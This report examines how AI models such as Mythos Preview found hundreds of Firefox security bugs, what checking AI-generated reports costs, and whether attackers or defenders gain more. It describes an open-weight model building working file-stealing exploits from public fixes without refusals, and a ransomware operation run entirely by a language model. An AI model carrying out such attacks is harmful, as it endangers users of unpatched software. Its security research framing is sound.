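### Firefox in 2026

Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in Firefox in 2025, 60 to 70 in both February and March 2026, and 423 in April, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos Preview found 271 of April's bugs, all fixed in Firefox 150. Outsiders reported 41, and Mozilla found the other 111 with the same model, other models and older tools. An earlier scan with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148, according to the announcement quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, though Mozilla also improved its methods between the two scans.

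Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 April bugs high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. SecurityWeek had inferred from the short list of official advisories that many were probably minor, but Mozilla later explained that it had grouped the bugs it found itself into a few entries. A high rating means that ordinary browsing could trigger the flaw and that an attacker might be able to use it, though Mozilla doesn't usually build an exploit to check. Few of the flaws were enough for a full attack on their own, because Firefox runs each website's code in a *sandbox*, a process with very limited rights, and an intruder needs a second flaw to get out.

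Mozilla had tried older models such as GPT-4 on its code and given up because so many of the reports were wrong. Results improved when it let an agent write and run a test to trigger each suspected flaw, and drop the idea if the test didn't crash the browser or otherwise show the fault. Mozilla ran many of these agents in parallel, each on one file, and connected them to its existing system for removing duplicates, rating bugs, testing repairs and releasing updates. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, and Mozilla describes long days over several months.

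Some of the best evidence for defence comes from the models' failed attacks. Security researchers had previously escaped the sandbox by tampering with *prototypes*, the templates from which a web program's objects inherit their behaviour. Mozilla had changed the browser so that prototypes in its privileged part can't be altered by default, instead of repairing these escapes one by one. The agents' logs showed that they tried many times to escape this way and failed every time.

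Majumdar and Chavan's paper shows why a repair that removes the cause of an attack is much more valuable than one that blocks only that attack. Suppose a system is open to 1,000 attacks, in 100 families of ten that share a cause, and each round of testing hits one of the 1,000 at random. If each repair blocks only the attack found, blocking all 1,000 takes about 7,500 rounds on average. If each repair removes the cause and so blocks the whole family, it takes about 520.

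Mozilla says it hasn't yet found all of Firefox's old flaws. In November, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reported that OpenAI had sent Mozilla a further 81 flaws with suggested fixes. These could be old flaws that earlier models missed or new ones that programmers had added since, and the total doesn't show which. Mozilla said in April that it had seen no bug that "couldn't have been found by an elite human researcher". If that remains true, defenders who can afford the search are removing the kind of flaw that only a few experts used to know about. The same OpenAI model reproduced 1,724 known flaws in the Linux kernel and built working exploits for 948 of them, which gives an idea of what it could do for attackers.

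Counts of published flaws are a poor guide to how AI is affecting the discovery and repair of flaws. Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each memory bug it finds itself, where it used to group them (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*), so the published number would have risen even if nothing had changed in the code.

### The cost of checking reports

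Unlike Mozilla, most open-source projects have no paid staff. Finding a possible flaw used to take long enough that the person reporting it had usually done much of the checking. A model can now produce a plausible report at almost no cost, but someone still has to check whether it is true.

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) estimates the cost of checking AI-generated bug reports from Anthropic's first scan of Firefox. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports, of which 22 were vulnerabilities, so the maintainers read about five reports for each vulnerability. If an expert costing $100 to $250 an hour spends between half an hour and two hours on a report, checking all 112 costs $5,600 to $56,000, or $255 to $2,545 per vulnerability. In another project, Anthropic spent under $20,000 on a thousand runs that produced "several dozen" findings. If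 that means 24 to 48, each cost at most $420 to $830 to find. The hours per report are a guess, but checking would be a minor expense only if that guess were far too high.

In terms of the leader-follower model, a better AI raises the finding rate *m* only as far as people can sort real flaws from false ones. Mozilla requires an agent to produce a working test, which moves much of this sorting work from the maintainer to whoever runs the model. Pesoli and colleagues expect companies that pay rewards for reported flaws to start paying less for suspicions and more for reports that include a test, an explanation of the danger and a proposed repair.

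Volunteer maintainers can't set a price for handling reports of flaws. Even a false report may require them to reconstruct unfamiliar code, try several versions and settings, and write a reply, often at night or at the weekend. Duplicate reports, which already clog the Linux security list, add to the load. Pesoli and colleagues argue that companies that depend on open-source software should pay for this work, since otherwise attackers and rich defenders can find flaws more cheaply while volunteers get more reports.

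### From a published repair to a working attack

A repair can also help the attacker. Firefox is open source, so anyone can read a fix and see where the flaw is before the update reaches users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested how much a low-skilled attacker could do with this. They gave GLM 5.3, a Z.ai model that anyone can download, only the information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. The model built web pages that read a file from a visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker without the visitor clicking anything.

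GLM 5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, after more than $100,000 of preparation and experiments, and the fastest took 12 hours. The published fix alone was not enough to attack the most recent versions, so GLM 5.3 also used a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla repaired on 27 October after the researchers reported it. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed, although they cost about as much in total.

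Firefox had already moved to faster releases in September, and both browsers now ship updates every week, which is still much longer than 12 hours. Ament and colleagues suggest holding back the code of a security fix until the update is ready, which would shorten the gap but not close it. An attacker can also compare the program before and after an update, and Anthropic has shown that Mythos can do this with Windows. Users who install updates late remain exposed however quickly the company releases them.

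Limiting the best models to trusted defenders gives them a head start until downloadable models catch up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best downloadable models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months in much of 2025. A few months was enough for Mozilla to clear hundreds of old bugs, but it would be far too short for a company whose backlog takes years to clear.

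### Who gains more

AI may favour attackers because they can try many targets. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, point out that a criminal after money doesn't need to break into any particular one. Suppose an agent costs $20 to run against a small firm's website and a break-in brings in $10,000. The criminal profits if more than one attempt in 500 succeeds, much as a botnet owner could live on one sale for every 12 million spam messages. Until now, small firms and obscure programs were safe largely because skilled intruders could earn more elsewhere. Zhuo and colleagues add that AI companies' safeguards can't stop someone who runs a downloaded model, and Ament and colleagues indeed met no refusals while building their attacks.

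Happe and colleagues also expect attackers to gain in the short term, though they think the same tools may eventually give more people access to good defence. They describe JadePuffer, a ransomware operation in July 2026, as the first documented one that a language model carried out entirely by itself.

Pesoli and colleagues argue that AI for finding software flaws favours defenders. A defender can repair a flaw as soon as someone confirms it, but an attacker usually has to make it work reliably, chain it with others and avoid detection. In 2024 one broker offered $5 million to $7 million for a complete way into an iPhone, so most of the value lay in these later steps. Attackers also have other ways in. In Verizon breach data that the paper cites, 22% of breaches began with stolen passwords, 20% with software flaws and 16% with phishing. Cheaper flaws would partly replace stolen passwords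 and phishing, so the total number of break-ins should rise by less than the supply of flaws.

The price argument is now weaker in one respect. In Anthropic's experiments, Opus 4.6 produced two exploits in several hundred attempts. Seven months later, GLM 5.3 chained two flaws for about $1,000. If models keep getting better at the later steps, defenders will lose the protection that the difficulty of those steps gave them. The argument about repair holds up better because it doesn't depend on attackers finding any step hard.

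Both cases are partly right because they are about different targets. Firefox has people who can check a report the same day and a way to update its users within a week, so AI raises both of its speeds in the leader-follower model. A hospital running an abandoned program has nobody to find the flaws or write the repair, so AI raises only the attacker's speed there. An average over the two would hide Firefox's gain and the hospital's loss, and the hospital would be worse off even if most software became safer.
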